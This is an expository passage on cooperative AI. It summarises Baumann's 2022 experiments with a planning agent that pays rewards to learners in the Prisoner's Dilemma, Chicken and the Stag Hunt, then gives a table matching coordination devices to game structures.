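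### Learning which payments to make

A designer who doesn't know the right payments might train an agent to find them. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) added a planning agent to games between two gradient learners. The planning agent observed their actions and gave them rewards and penalties of up to 3 points to try to raise the total of their original payoffs. Like LOLA, it accounted for the agents' next learning step. It adjusted its payments according to how much they would shift an agent toward cooperation and how much that shift would raise the total.

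All three games had R = 3 and P = 1. T and S were 4 and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3.5 and 2 in Chicken, and 2 and 0 in the Stag Hunt. Each learner started with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs. For the last row, Baumann switched off the unrestricted planner and let the agents learn for another 4,000 rounds.

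| Planner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Unrestricted | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Redistribution only | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Unrestricted, then switched off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

A planner that could only move reward between the agents did best in Chicken and worst in the Stag Hunt. Baumann suggests that in Chicken, the planner mainly has to stop one agent from exploiting the other, which a transfer does directly. In the Stag Hunt, exploitation is already unattractive, so it would help more to reward joint hunting and penalize joint foraging, but redistribution can't raise or lower both agents' rewards at once.

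This can't be the whole explanation, because a transfer of slightly more than 1 from a lone hare hunter to a lone stag hunter would make hunting stag dominant. The planner could make such a transfer but didn't always learn to. The large variation between runs is consistent with seven successes near 99 per cent and three failures near zero.

The planner's learning rule may explain this. When the partner defects, an agent that switches to cooperation raises the pair's total by 3.5 in Chicken, 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 in the Stag Hunt. As agents choose hare more often, the planner therefore gets less evidence that encouraging stag is worthwhile. The redistribution planner's success follows the same order across the three games.

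Once the agents were cooperating in the Stag Hunt, they continued to do so without the planner, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of that game. In the other two games, one or both agents learned to defect again. Temporary incentives may therefore be enough in a Stag Hunt, while a Prisoner's Dilemma needs a lasting threat of penalties, even if the planner rarely has to use it.

These planners had exact information about how the agents' policies affected their payoffs. When the unrestricted planner estimated this from experience instead, mutual cooperation fell to 61 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52 per cent in Chicken, but only to 96 per cent in the Stag Hunt. In the Coin Game, cooperation improved somewhat, but the five training runs differed widely and none reached full cooperation.

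### Matching the device to the game

| Structure | Typical failure | Suitable device |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect, whatever they promise | Enforced transfers, a mediator or conditional commitments |
| Stag Hunt | Both choose the safe action | Messages, a visible first move or temporary incentives |
| Chicken and the Volunteer's Dilemma | Nobody acts, or one player exploits another | A lottery, a fixed order of moves or transfers to those who act |
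| Battle of the Sexes | Each insists on a different option | A single speaker, a lottery or turn-taking |
| Indivisible prize | Both claim it, or the loser fights | Payment in something divisible, with a guarantee that it will arrive |
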